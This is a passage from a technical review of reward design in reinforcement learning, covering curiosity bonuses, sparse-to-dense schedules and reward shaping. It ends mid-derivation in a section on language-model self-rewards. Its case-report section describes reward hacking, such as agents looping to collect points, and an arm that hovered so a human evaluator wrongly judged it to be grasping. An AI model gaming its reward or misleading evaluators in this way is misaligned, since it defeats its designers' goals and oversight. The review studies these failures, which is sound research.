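Choosing goals well improved results. When a random policy proposed the goals, agents adapted a little in the first episodes and then stopped improving. Estimating difficulty from the first attempt instead of the last ones also worsened results, especially in the harder worlds.

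ULEE is unusual among these methods because it rewards the agent for reaching a particular goal, so its reward is closer to a sparse task reward than to a bonus at every step. But the comparison with DIAYN does not isolate the effect of reward timing, because the two methods also differ in their goals, memory and how they adapt. The experiments also do not compare ULEE with curiosity pretraining, because they used RND only as a bonus for agents trained from scratch.

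Pappalardo tested how the definition of a goal affects performance on later tasks by pretraining both ULEE and DIAYN with each of two definitions. In one, the agent had to bring about a certain number of each kind of object on the grid. In the other, it had to reproduce the exact layout, including its own position. The table gives the agents' average returns on standard MiniGrid tasks after 20 episodes of adaptation, over four seeds.

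| Task | DIAYN, object counts | DIAYN, exact layout | ULEE, object counts | ULEE, exact layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| Unlock a door and pick up an object | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| DoorKey, 8 × 8 grid | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Cross an empty 16 × 16 room | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.53 |

ULEE learned to unlock doors when its goals were based on object counts, which the agent can only reach by changing objects. It almost never unlocked anything when goals were based on the exact layout, since it can often reach those by walking to the right cell. Layout goals did better in the empty room, where the task only requires walking, though results there varied widely between seeds. The algorithm, curriculum and pretraining worlds were the same in both cases, so whether ULEE agents learned to use keys depended on how goals were defined.

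## Experiments on dense, sparse and mixed rewards while the task is learned

In many experiments without a pretraining phase, the agent can earn the task reward from the start, and researchers vary how often it arrives or add an intrinsic bonus. These experiments are relevant to pretraining mainly when the agent goes a long time without task reward, either by design or because it never reaches the goal.

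### Fifty-four environments without a task reward

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a two-player version of Pong, two simulated robot tasks and two 3D mazes. The reward was a forward model's prediction error, as in ICM. They recorded the game scores but did not train on them.

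They also hid the end of each episode from the agents. In Breakout, a reward of 1 point for every step alive is enough to produce a high score, so signaling the end of the game would give the agent a hint about the task. Without that signal, losing only returns the agent to the opening screen. The forward model predicts that screen well, so the agent earns little curiosity reward there, and the agents still learned to stay alive.

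Agents that used features from an inverse model outscored a random agent in 71 to 75% of the Atari games, depending on how Burda and colleagues counted. Agents that used features from a fixed random network did so in 67 to 70%. Predicting raw pixels worked badly everywhere. In Breakout, each hit removes a brick and makes the pattern of remaining bricks more complicated, so an agent looking for surprises also collects points. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers lead players from one new thing to the next, so novelty and score rise together.

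Curiosity did not always improve the game score. In a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents sometimes did worse than random ones. In Pong, episodes kept getting longer after the score had levelled off, because the agent kept the ball in play instead of winning points. When curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies eventually got so long that the Atari emulator malfunctioned.

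None of these agents went on to train on the game's score, so the results do not measure how well curiosity prepares an agent for a task. An experiment with Super Mario Bros. came closer. Burda and colleagues trained agents on the first level, continued training them on the second or third, and compared them with agents trained from scratch on the later level. Both kinds of features gave the agents a head start on the second level, which looks similar to the first. On the third level, which has a night-time colour scheme, only agents with inverse-model features still benefited. Curiosity was the only reward throughout, so the head start was in exploring a new level.

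### One reward at the end of a nine-room maze

Burda and colleagues also tested curiosity as a bonus added to a task reward. An agent started in the first room of a 3D maze and earned 1 point for reaching the ninth, with no other task reward. It could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. Agents with only the task reward never found the goal, while most agents with the curiosity bonus learned to reach it every time. Both groups received the task reward on the same schedule, so the difference in results came from the dense bonus.

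The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched the television to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, but some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after much longer training.

In the noisy-television problem, the television shows random pictures, so the forward model's error on them never fades, while its error elsewhere in the maze shrinks as the agent becomes familiar with the rooms. Changing the channel eventually earns more curiosity reward than walking through the maze. Features from an inverse model do not filter out the television, because the agent's own actions change the picture. The problem could be worse in pretraining, because no goal reward draws the agent away from the screen.

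Results were less clear in five Atari games with sparse rewards, where Burda and colleagues added the curiosity reward at one-hundredth of its usual size. They report an improvement in four of the five. In Montezuma's Revenge, the average score rose from 1,783 to 2,505, but in Private Eye it fell from 5,020 to 3,037. In Venture it rose from 0 to 416 with a standard error of 416, as would happen if one of three runs scored about 1,250 and the others scored nothing. In the paper's appendix, they describe the overall difference as not large and suggest that the size of the curiosity reward needed tuning.

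### When a bonus gets in the way

In a larger comparison, Chen, Hong and colleagues trained agents on 61 Atari games with the task reward alone or with an added RND novelty bonus (*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, 2022). Averaged over the games, a run with the bonus had an estimated 49% chance of outscoring a run without it. The bonus helped greatly in Montezuma's Revenge and hurt in James Bond. They also cite a 2019 benchmark by Adrien Ali Taïga and colleagues, in which intrinsic rewards did not consistently beat simple random exploration across Atari games.

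Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small map. The goal is at the top, and a corridor at the bottom contains dots that move to new places in every episode. The dots always count as new under RND, and they are easier to reach than the goal. Agents with the RND bonus kept exploring the corridor and did worse than agents with only the task reward.

A designer could make the bonus smaller, but the right size varies by game. In tests on six games, no single weight on the bonus improved results in all of them. A bonus roughly equal in size to the task reward improved results in James Bond but worsened them in Yars' Revenge.

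Chen and colleagues therefore let the weight change during training. Their method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), trains two policies, one on the task reward alone and one on

(1 + α) × task reward + intrinsic reward.

EIPO trains the second policy to collect as much intrinsic reward as it can without earning less task reward than the first. If the second policy earns less task reward, EIPO raises α, which makes the intrinsic reward matter less. If it earns more, EIPO lowers α to allow more exploration. On the small map, α fell until the agents began to find the goal and rose once they were reaching it regularly.

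| Agent | Chance of outscoring the task reward alone |
|---|---|
| Plain RND bonus | 49% |
| RND bonus, with the task reward rescaled | 54% |
| The same, with two policies kept similar | 51% |
| The same, with a bonus that shrinks on a fixed schedule | 57% |
| EIPO | 65% |

The fixed schedule recovered about half of EIPO's gain over the plain bonus. It is based on the assumption that an agent needs less exploration as training goes on, which was true in most games. But in Carnival, α fell late in training, and the agent's score jumped at the same time. EIPO's advantage was also less consistent when ICM supplied the bonus.

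All these agents were learning the task while the bonus was active, so EIPO can check at any time whether exploration is improving the task score. A designer cannot do this during pretraining, because there is no task score yet. An agent rewarded for novelty would still be distracted during pretraining, though. On the small map, it would spend that time practising in the bottom corridor.

Experiments with simulated robots support the expectation that a bonus is unnecessary when the task reward is dense, but not that it is useful when the task reward is sparse. Malomgré and Simoens (2025), in *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration*, first gave agents the usual dense reward for moving forward, plus a curiosity or novelty bonus of about 1% of its size. The learning curves show that even this small bonus could slow learning.

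They then made the task reward sparse by giving it only when the robot passed a checkpoint along a track. Most robots lost a point if a fall ended the episode early. The table gives average returns over five seeds.

| Reward | Two-legged walker | Half-cheetah | Four-legged ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 23.5 | 89.3 | 4.3 |
| Task reward and RND | 14.2 | 52.8 | −0.2 |
| Task reward and ICM | −0.2 | 56.6 | −0.1 |
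| Similarity to an expert only | 48.8 | 263.4 | 530.6 |
| Task reward and similarity to an expert | 35.0 | 127.9 | 526.6 |

RND and ICM lowered the average return of every robot, although RND's effects on the walker and half-cheetah were within the variation between runs. A likely reason is that the robots' observations left out their position on the track, so a novelty bonus could reward an unfamiliar posture but not a new location. In the nine-room maze, by contrast, the camera image changed as the agent moved from room to room. Whether a bonus helps with a sparse reward thus seems to depend on whether the agent encounters new observations on the way to the goal.

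The reward for similarity worked much better. Malomgré and Simoens trained networks to reconstruct states recorded from an expert, then rewarded agents for reaching states that the networks reconstructed well. This reward is dense, but it requires examples of someone doing the task, and it can fail. With expert recordings and the usual dense half-cheetah task, agents trained on similarity alone stayed near the start, where the networks already reconstructed the states well. Their average return was −326, compared with 11,217 for agents trained on the task reward alone.

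In one of their comparisons, some agents first practised from states taken from the expert's recordings, then trained on the dense task reward without further guidance. This pretraining raised the ant's average return from 3,604 to 4,816, but lowered the half-cheetah's to 2,113, less than a fifth of what it achieved when it started from random weights.

### Switching from sparse to dense rewards

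Researchers can also leave out intrinsic rewards and change the density of the task reward during training. *Unveiling the Significance of Toddler-Inspired Reward Transition in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared four schedules: sparse throughout, dense throughout, sparse then dense, and dense then sparse. In most tasks, agents received the sparse reward only for reaching the goal, and the dense version added potential-based shaping for getting closer. *From Sparse to Dense* (Park, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended the study to mazes built in Minecraft.

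The idea came from toddlers, who explore freely before they pursue specific goals. The 2025 paper also draws a parallel with experiments by the psychologist Edward Tolman, in which some rats explored a maze without reward. Once rewards appeared, these rats did better than rats rewarded from the start, apparently because they had already learned the layout.

The performance scores in the table are not comparable between rows. Where a cell has three scores, they are for an early, middle and late switch, all within the first 40% of training.

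| Task | Sparse | Dense | Sparse then dense | Dense then sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land a spacecraft | 143 | 140 | 139, 63, 169 | 141, 131, 142 |
| Touch a target with a balanced pole | 0.1 | 3.9 | 3.2, 14.6, 5.3 | 1.6, 0.4, 1.0 |
| Reach a point with a robotic arm | 0 | 64 | 66, 66, 94 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Cross-shaped maze, second goal | 58 | 69 | 70, 77, 75 | 56, 57, 52 |
| Cross-shaped maze, third goal | 57 | 58 | 64, 63, 58 | 55, 57, 54 |
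| Playroom maze | 18 | 19 | 23, 22, 26 | 16, 17, 18 |

In every row, the best score comes from an agent that switched from sparse to dense rewards. Agents on this schedule also did best in a first-person navigation task, including when Park and colleagues used wall textures the agents had never seen. Agents with an added novelty bonus did badly in the spacecraft and arm tasks.

The table somewhat overstates this schedule's advantage, because it shows the best of three switching times but only one version of the dense schedule. With the robotic arm, an early or middle switch did no better than dense rewards throughout. In the spacecraft task, a middle switch did much worse on average, with a standard deviation of 161 points between runs. Scores also varied widely in the pole task, where the best schedule scored 14.6 ± 11.0 and dense rewards scored 3.9 ± 4.6. The evidence is more consistent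 in the playroom maze, where all three switching times beat both fixed schedules.

The comparison with dense-then-sparse rewards is less informative than it looks, because the two schedules also differ in how long they provide dense rewards. The arm trained for 25,000 episodes, with the reward type switching after 1,000, 2,000 or 3,000. Agents that ended with dense rewards therefore had them for at least 88% of training, while agents that began with them had them for at most 12%. Since the arm learned nothing from sparse rewards, the zeros in the last column may only mean that the dense phase was too short. Switching halfway would give both orders the same number of episodes with each reward.

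The spacecraft task also lacks a truly sparse phase. Its "sparse" reward was the game's standard one, which already gives points for descending, touching down gently and landing on each leg. This may explain why agents given only that reward did as well as those given the dense one.

The arm experiment comes closest to pretraining. Agents with sparse rewards throughout scored zero, so an agent that switched to dense rewards after 3,000 episodes had probably received almost no reward for reaching the goal until then. Yet it finished with a score of 94, compared with 64 for agents with dense rewards throughout. The learning algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, gives a bonus for varied actions, which probably kept the arm moving more or less at random during the sparse phase. It also stores past experience and keeps learning from it, so a large, varied collection of movements could have helped the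 agent once the dense reward began.

If so, even undirected practice can be useful before a dense task reward, at least when the body and physics stay the same. The experiment does not establish this explanation, but it could be tested by giving dense-reward agents the same stored movements from the start and seeing whether the difference disappears.

In the mazes, agents in a sparse phase took more varied routes than agents with dense rewards, which headed more directly for the goal. Park and colleagues argue that this wider experience gave the sparse-phase agents better starting weights. Agents that received only the sparse reward still learned part of the task, so that reward was not negligible here.

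### Does the switch lead to flatter minima?

Both papers offer flat minima as a further explanation for the benefit. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a number called the loss, and a minimum is flat if small changes to the final weights hardly raise the loss. Some researchers associate flat minima with better performance in unfamiliar situations. Park and colleagues measured sharpness as the largest rise in loss within a distance of 0.02 from the final weights, so a lower value means a flatter minimum.

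| Task | Best sparse-then-dense schedule | Dense | Sparse | Dense then sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft | 7.5 ± 3.4 | 8.7 ± 4.4 | 9.0 ± 2.8 | 9.0 to 11.3 |
| Pole | 0.01 ± 0.15 | 0.19 ± 0.03 | 0.08 ± 0.57 | 0.02 to 0.16 |
| Robotic arm | 0.61 ± 0.04 | 0.67 ± 0.01 | 0.09 ± 0.52 | 0.47 to 0.56 |

The differences are small compared with the spread in the first two tasks. With the robotic arm, agents that never learned to reach the target had flatter minima than the agents that learned it best. Park and colleagues attribute the low sharpness under sparse rewards to stalled learning, which is plausible, but it also means that a flat minimum does not indicate a good policy. Switching did not reliably reduce sharpness. In the spacecraft task, average sharpness was 27 with the early switch and 1,232 with the middle switch.

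The 2024 paper also measured the depth of dips in the loss after the switch. For the arm, the sparse-then-dense agents had the deepest dips of any schedule at the first four measurements and the shallowest only at the fifth. That could fit an improvement late in training, but not a general smoothing effect. The playroom maze scores are better evidence for the sparse-then-dense schedule than these measurements, and they hold whether or not the smoothing explanation is right.

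### Scoring the whole episode

Giving the reward at the end of an episode lets the designer judge exploration as a whole, which can help when the environment changes every episode. Suppose the third cell of a corridor has one of ten random appearances. A reward for rarely seen states draws the agent back to that cell because it often looks new, even though stopping there is poor exploration. It would be better to base the reward on the share of the corridor the agent covered.

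Zha, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Rank the Episodes*, built a method called RAPID on this idea. Each episode gets a score made up of three parts:

score = task reward + 0.1 × (different states ÷ total states) + 0.001 × (average of 1/√N(s)),

where N(s) is the number of visits to a state over the whole of training. An episode with eight states, seven of them different, gets 0.0875 for the second part.

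RAPID attaches this score to every step of the episode and keeps the 10,000 best-scoring steps in a buffer. Alongside ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent practises choosing the stored action in each stored state. The simplest alternative would be to give the agent the score as a reward on the last step, but Zha and colleagues expected this to work poorly because the reward would still be sparse and could distract from the task, and the agent would learn from each good episode only once.

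The table compares RAPID with agents that used the score directly as a reward and with agents that imitated stored steps without ranking them. It shows average best returns in four MiniGrid tasks.

| Task | RAPID | Score as a reward | Imitation without ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven small rooms | 0.787 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| Twelve large rooms | 0.644 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Locked room, easiest version | 0.934 | 0.018 | 0.527 |
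| Locked room, hardest version | 0.473 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

The same information about exploration was nearly useless as a reward but highly effective for choosing which episodes to imitate. Imitation gives the agent something to learn at every step, so it no longer has to work out which actions led to a high score. It crudely treats all steps in a good episode as equally good, but unhelpful steps also appear in the poor episodes that the ranking discards.

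This is strong evidence against a naive end-of-episode exploration reward, but it doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because Zha and colleagues did not test the same score given in parts during the episode. The closest comparison is a visit-count reward given at every step, which did as well as RAPID on the easiest locked-room task, where the whole-episode reward failed. But the visit-count reward measured something different and had its own tuned weight. The whole-episode reward may also have been too small, since even perfect coverage adds only 0.1 points. In the hardest locked-room task, only RAPID reached the goal within 20 million steps.

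An agent can still learn from a late reward if the algorithm suits it. In simulated robot tasks, Zha and colleagues added up the usual step-by-step rewards and gave the total at the end. The ordinary reinforcement-learning update made results worse on this schedule, so they switched it off and trained by imitation alone. The agent's return on a swimming task exceeded 200, higher than some published results with dense rewards.

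Zha and colleagues also removed the task reward in the maze of twelve large rooms, leaving only the exploration scores. Agents still averaged a return of nearly 0.5, compared with about 0.6 with the task reward. They usually reached the goal, but not by the shortest route. This setup is close to the first phase of pretraining, and the result shows that an agent can learn to explore changing mazes from scores computed only at the end of each episode. The test favours exploration, because the goal is always in the last room and an agent that visits every room will reach it.

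## Case reports: agents misled by dense or intrinsic rewards

An agent that keeps changing television channels instead of walking to the goal has learned the behavior it was rewarded for, so the fault lies in the reward. This failure is called reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, attribute it to how people specify the task rather than to a flaw in the learning algorithm. They add that it can be a good sign for someone who only wants to test an algorithm, since the agent has found a new way to earn reward.

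In 2022, Joar Skalse and colleagues formally defined a stand-in reward as hackable if some change of policy raises the stand-in and lowers the true reward. They proved that if the agent may use any policy, including random ones, a stand-in is unhackable only when it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or when one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. An imperfect reward is therefore nearly always hackable in principle, but an agent may never find a policy change that exploits it.

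A case report describes an agent that was misled by its reward. It can show that a failure is possible and how it came about, but not how often it happens. By 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had gathered around 60 examples of such failures from earlier lists and from other researchers. The failure rate can't be calculated from their list, because nobody counted the training runs that went as planned and people are more likely to report a failure if it is surprising or funny.

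### Payments that an agent can collect repeatedly

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they tried to guide it there by rewarding it for riding toward the goal, but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent instead rode around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. In the passage that Klassen quotes, the researchers explain that their reward function favoured this behaviour and that circles of a certain size are physically very stable on a bicycle.

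To see why circling scored higher, suppose the goal is 1,000 metres away and the agent gets 1 point per metre of progress towards it, with no penalty for moving away. A straight ride earns 1,000 points in total. Each lap of a circle with a 30-metre radius earns about 60 points, because the bicycle gets about 60 metres closer on one half of the lap before going back on the other. After 17 laps, the agent has earned more than it would by riding to the goal. It can also start earning points this way as soon as it can stay upright.

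OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar loop in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well an agent raced, and included the game in an internal benchmark. Their agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players, and more than it could have earned by completing the course normally.

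Krakovna and colleagues describe the boat's points as a badly designed shaping reward, but in OpenAI's account they were the game's own score, not a bonus anyone had added. The researchers' mistake was to trust a score meant for human players, who would mostly try to finish the race anyway.

Potential-based shaping removes such loops, because the agent loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way out. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known shaping failures to bonuses without this property, and gave methods for building potentials from distances or subgoals. In a subgoal example that Klassen presents, an agent must collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. The potential is

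Φ(s) = −((5 − n − 0.5) / 5) × t,

where n is the number of subgoals the agent has completed and t is an estimate of the number of steps needed to reach the goal. If t is 40, the potential starts at −36 and rises to −28 with the first flag. Without discounting, each flag is worth 8 points. The agent can't collect them twice, because n never goes down.

This works only if the state includes which flags the agent has already collected. The designer also has to know the subgoals and their order, which is most of the solution. A reward that shrinks with repetition, like C-BET's, doesn't require that knowledge, but it eventually stops guiding the agent unless something resets the counts.

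### Measures that come apart from the goal

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. They gave the agent an intermediate reward for grasping the first brick. The published criterion for a grasp was that the brick be at least 3 centimetres above the table, which is possible only if the arm is holding it.

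One earlier version rewarded the agent for the height of the brick's underside, according to Krakovna and colleagues. The designers expected the agent to lift the brick, but it flipped the brick over instead, which left the underside facing up and earned the reward without a grasp. Flipping a brick takes far less precision than lifting it and lining it up with another.

Popov and colleagues mention a less famous failure with a similar cause, in which rewards for reaching and grasping sometimes produced a grip unsuitable for stacking. The agent had picked up the brick, but the reward did not depend on how the agent held it.

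To fix this, Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring that the brick's top face be above its bottom face and that its bottom face line up with the top of the other brick. They warn that it is easy to miss one of these criteria. Better learning algorithms increase the risk because they can find intricate loopholes that weaker ones would not.

Designers can also learn the reward from people's judgments, since recognising a stacked brick is easier than defining one, but this replaces one measure with another. In a 2017 experiment that Krakovna and colleagues cite, an agent learned to hover a robot hand between the camera and an object, so that the hand looked to the human evaluator as if it were grasping the object when it was not. OpenAI suggested human feedback for the boat race too, along with imitating human players or inferring a "common sense" reward from many similar games. It acknowledged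 that the last approach could go wrong, because an agent trained on games with a small penalty for driving off the road might conclude that driving off the road hardly matters where the stakes are higher.

Intrinsic rewards also depend on measures that people choose. The C-BET variant that counted changes in the forward view produced agents that mostly turned on the spot. This is less clearly reward hacking, since pretraining has no task for the agent to neglect. But the designers hoped the agents would interact with objects, and the measure rewarded turning, which was easier.

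### Bonuses that outlast their use

A bonus may help an agent at first and hinder it later. Popov and colleagues trained an agent that learned to pick up a brick but would not stack it, because stacking meant losing the grasping reward before earning the stacking reward.

Their published reward values help explain this. The agent gets 0.25 points for each step it holds the brick and 1 point for each step the bricks are stacked. Suppose 100 steps remain and stacking takes 10 steps, during which the agent earns nothing. Holding the brick to the end earns 25 points, while a successful stack earns 90. If a failed attempt earns nothing, trying to stack earns more on average than holding only when the agent succeeds in more than about 28% of its attempts. The best policy is still to stack the bricks, but the bonus for holding can keep a learner from practicing enough to discover it.

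Popov and colleagues added intermediate rewards that rose from 0.25 toward 0.5 as the held brick approached the right place on the other brick. Calculating these rewards requires tracking both bricks, which would need extra equipment on a real robot.

In the original work on RND, a novelty bonus meant to help video-game agents find new rooms and treasure led them to position themselves next to hazards. The researchers called this behaviour "dancing with skulls". Villalobos-Arias and colleagues explain that situations close to a hazard are rare and so earn a high novelty reward, which the agents pursued at the expense of playing the game.

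Designers who phase out a bonus risk the decline that Forbes and colleagues saw in Montezuma's Revenge. Adjusting the bonus, as Chen and colleagues do, requires a task score. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues cite a third approach, Action Guidance, which Shengyi Huang and Santiago Ontañón tested in a real-time strategy game. It trains the main policy only on the task reward and a separate policy on the shaped reward. The main policy must be able to learn from another policy's actions, which rules out some common algorithms.

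### Measuring behaviour as well as score

Researchers usually judge intrinsic rewards by the task score, which can miss changes in the agent's behaviour. In *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues measured both score and behaviour. They included tasks that agents can learn without an intrinsic reward so that they had normal behaviour to compare with.

The study used five MiniGrid maps: two sizes of DoorKey, an empty room, a set of four connected rooms, and a room whose red and blue doors the agent must open in that order. Agents received the task reward plus one of three bonuses:

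- a bonus for rarely visited states
- a bonus for an unpredictable policy, called Max Entropy
- the ICM curiosity reward

Each bonus also had a version with generalised reward matching (GRM), which generalises potential-based intrinsic motivation. The researchers trained ten agents for each combination and adjusted the size of the bonus by hand for each map.

They recorded task returns and the share of the map agents visited, and drew heatmaps of where agents spent their time. They calculated policy divergence, the score from 0 to 2, by comparing how often agents with and without a bonus occupied each cell. A score of 0.6 means the agents spent 30% of their time in different places. The table gives the score without GRM, then with it. It omits the larger DoorKey, which most agents failed to learn.

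| Bonus | DoorKey | Empty room | Four rooms | Two doors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare states | 0.40, 0.37 | 0.42, 0.79 | 0.62, 0.72 | 0.50, 0.61 |
| Max Entropy | 0.43, 0.48 | 0.77, 0.78 | 0.84, 0.67 | 0.99, 0.55 |
| ICM | 0.31, 0.49 | 0.27, 0.32 | 0.76, 0.74 | 0.77, 0.63 |

GRM made agents behave more like agents without a bonus in five of the twelve comparisons and less like them in the other seven. The average was about 0.6 both with and without GRM.

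A high divergence was not necessarily bad. In the empty room, agents without a bonus sometimes took routes with extra turns, while those with the Max Entropy bonus kept to a more efficient route. On the smaller DoorKey, two of the ten agents without a bonus never learned the task, and the bonus for rare states produced the fastest learning. On the larger one, only agents with that bonus learned the task, in four of ten runs without GRM and six of ten with it.

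Agents came closest to reward hacking in the four-rooms environment. Most of the bonuses lowered the average return there, and heatmaps show that agents with Max Entropy or ICM kept exploring inside rooms when they should have moved on. Adding GRM reduced this behavior for both bonuses. In the two-door environment, Max Entropy agents learned to pass through the red door but apparently ignored the blue one. Adding GRM got them to use both doors, though they moved erratically.

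These divergence scores probably overstate the effect of the bonuses. The highest score, 0.99, is for a Max Entropy bonus that the researchers multiplied by one-millionth. Over an episode, this bonus could add less than a thousandth of a point to the return, while solving the task adds nearly 1 point. Such a small bonus might matter before the agent finds any task reward, if the algorithm rescales its learning signal. But much of the difference could also be ordinary variation between runs. The study does not report a comparison between two groups of agents trained without a bonus, which would show how much.

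Training was also short, at about 2 million steps compared with 40 million in the experiment by Kayal and colleagues that the paper follows. The paper gives inconsistent totals, so the 2 million figure is calculated from its settings (1,000 rounds of 128 steps in 16 copies of the environment). Villalobos-Arias and colleagues conclude that GRM's guarantee about the best policy may matter little when training is limited. They suggest starting with a bonus for rare states and later switching to Max Entropy, which tended to make behaviour more consistent once agents regularly found the goal.

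### The case for rewarding only success

A designer could avoid all these bonuses and reward only the finished task. An agent riding a bicycle gains nothing by circling if it is rewarded only at the goal, and an arm gains nothing by holding a brick if it is rewarded only for stacking. The definition of success must be correct, because an agent rewarded at the end for raising the brick's underside would still flip the brick rather than stack it.

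A common objection to rewarding only success is that the agent may never succeed, and so never learn. Popov and colleagues tested this with four rewards for the full stacking task, using ten agents for each reward. In one set of runs, both bricks always started on the table. In another, some episodes started with the first brick already in the gripper.

| Reward | Both bricks on the table | Sometimes starting with a brick in hand |
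|---|---|---|
| Success only | No learning | No learning |
| Success and grasping | Slowly learned to grasp | Some agents learned the full task |
| Success, reaching and grasping | Learned to grasp sooner, but did not stack | Better than from the table |
| The same, plus rewards for getting closer | Learned the full task | Learned it faster and more reliably |

*Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (2017) reports similar difficulty with a simulated robot hand. Rewarding the agent only for completing the task was mostly ineffective, except when the task was to turn an object within the hand. Reinforcement learning without human demonstrations also produced unnatural movements. Adding demonstrations reduced these problems considerably.

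Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, use the idea of a reward horizon to explain the difficulty. The horizon is the number of decisions an agent must make before it gets accurate feedback. They analyse a simple algorithm that tries every policy within the horizon. There are up to kᴴ⁻¹ × Aᴴ of these, for A actions, H steps and at most k possible results of each action. With five actions and no randomness, that is 25 policies for a horizon of 2 and about 30 billion for a horizon of 15. When all the feedback comes at the end of a task, the horizon is as long as the task, but a good shaping reward shortens it.

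A badly designed dense reward can also shorten the horizon. The bicycle-riding agent could discover within a few steps that riding toward the goal earned points, which made circling easy to learn. A short horizon helps only if the early rewards favour the policy the designer wants.

Popov and colleagues also found a way to train agents with a reward only for success. They ran an already trained controller for a random number of steps, then let the new agent take over from wherever the arm and bricks happened to be. Some episodes therefore began just before the bricks came together, and others began near the start of the task. Every agent learned the full task within 1 million steps, compared with nearly 10 million for the most detailed shaping reward. However, the method requires a controller or human demonstrator that can already do the task, and the 1 million steps don't include training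 that controller.

### When only pretraining uses the misleading reward

In a two-phase procedure, the misleading reward disappears before the agent starts its real task. The reports on the boat and the brick describe no further training on a corrected reward, so they don't show whether their agents would then have recovered. *Minding Motivation* kept its bonuses throughout. There is little direct evidence on whether agents recover once a misleading reward is removed, so most of what follows is inference.

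Recovery should be easiest when the task reward is dense. Suppose fine-tuning gives the bicycle agent 1 point for each metre toward the goal and takes away 1 point for each metre away from it. A full lap now earns nothing, and the agent can learn this within seconds. It also keeps its ability to balance, which an agent with random weights would have to learn first. Pretraining on the faulty reward could then save time overall.

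If the task reward arrives only at the goal, the circling bicycle receives no reward, and its returns don't show that circling is a mistake. Learning to circle may also have made the agent less likely than an untrained one to try anything else. Suppose leaving a loop takes ten particular actions in a row. An agent that chooses evenly among five actions takes them about once in 10 million attempts. If pretraining has reduced the probability of each of those actions to 1%, the agent takes them once in 10²⁰ attempts.

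Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping bonuses and initial values gives some reason to think an agent can recover from a bad start. But the agent has to visit the states where its values are wrong to correct them, and a pretrained actor may rarely go there.

The closest experiments gave mixed results. Parisi and colleagues added a useless colour-changing ball to pretraining, and it improved transfer for agents rewarded for rare states. In URLB, however, pretraining with several intrinsic rewards left agents worse off than starting from random weights. Neither experiment compared a reward that had a known loophole with a corrected version of it.

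The boat race would suit such a comparison. One group of agents would pretrain with the ordinary targets, and another with targets that give a reward only once per race. Both groups, and a third with no pretraining, would then train on a reward for finishing. Repeating this second phase with a reward for progress along the course would show whether recovery depends on dense feedback.

Designers can also use a misled agent to supply starting positions for training a new agent. Popov and colleagues suggest that the controller supplying these positions needs to solve only part of the task. An agent that picks up the brick and never lets go would be a poor policy to fine-tune for stacking, but it could still put the brick in the gripper at the start of each episode.

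## Evidence from language models: self-generated rewards and step-by-step rewards

Large language models also learn in phases, starting with predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast collection of text. Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model receives a question, such as a maths problem, and writes an answer one token at a time. Each token is an action, and the whole answer is an episode. A checking program usually gives a single reward at the end, such as 1 if the final number is correct and 0 if not.

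Most of the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm with no critic. The model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of 16 answers to a question are correct, GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so GRPO does not assign credit within the answer. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

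An agent with random weights in DoorKey would nearly always be in that position, but a language model usually is not, because it starts with broad knowledge from text. DeepSeek trained a model with rewards for correct answers and the required format. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model could thus solve about one problem in six before it received any reward.

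### Rewards for confidence and agreement

A checking program needs correct answers, which people usually have to supply. Some methods avoid this by computing the reward from the model's own output. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studies two families of such rewards. Confidence rewards favour answers to which the model assigns a high probability, and agreement rewards favour answers that match the majority. For example, if five of the model's eight answers to a problem are 12, an agreement reward gives each of those five 1 point and the other three nothing, whether or not 12 is correct.

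These rewards work in the opposite direction from curiosity, because they favour what the model already prefers and grow with practice.

The derivation for majority voting is short. Let p be the probability that the model gives the majority answer. Suppose each update maximises

expected reward − β × KL(new policy ‖ current policy),

where β sets the penalty for moving away from the current policy. The best new policy multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(reward/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. This gives

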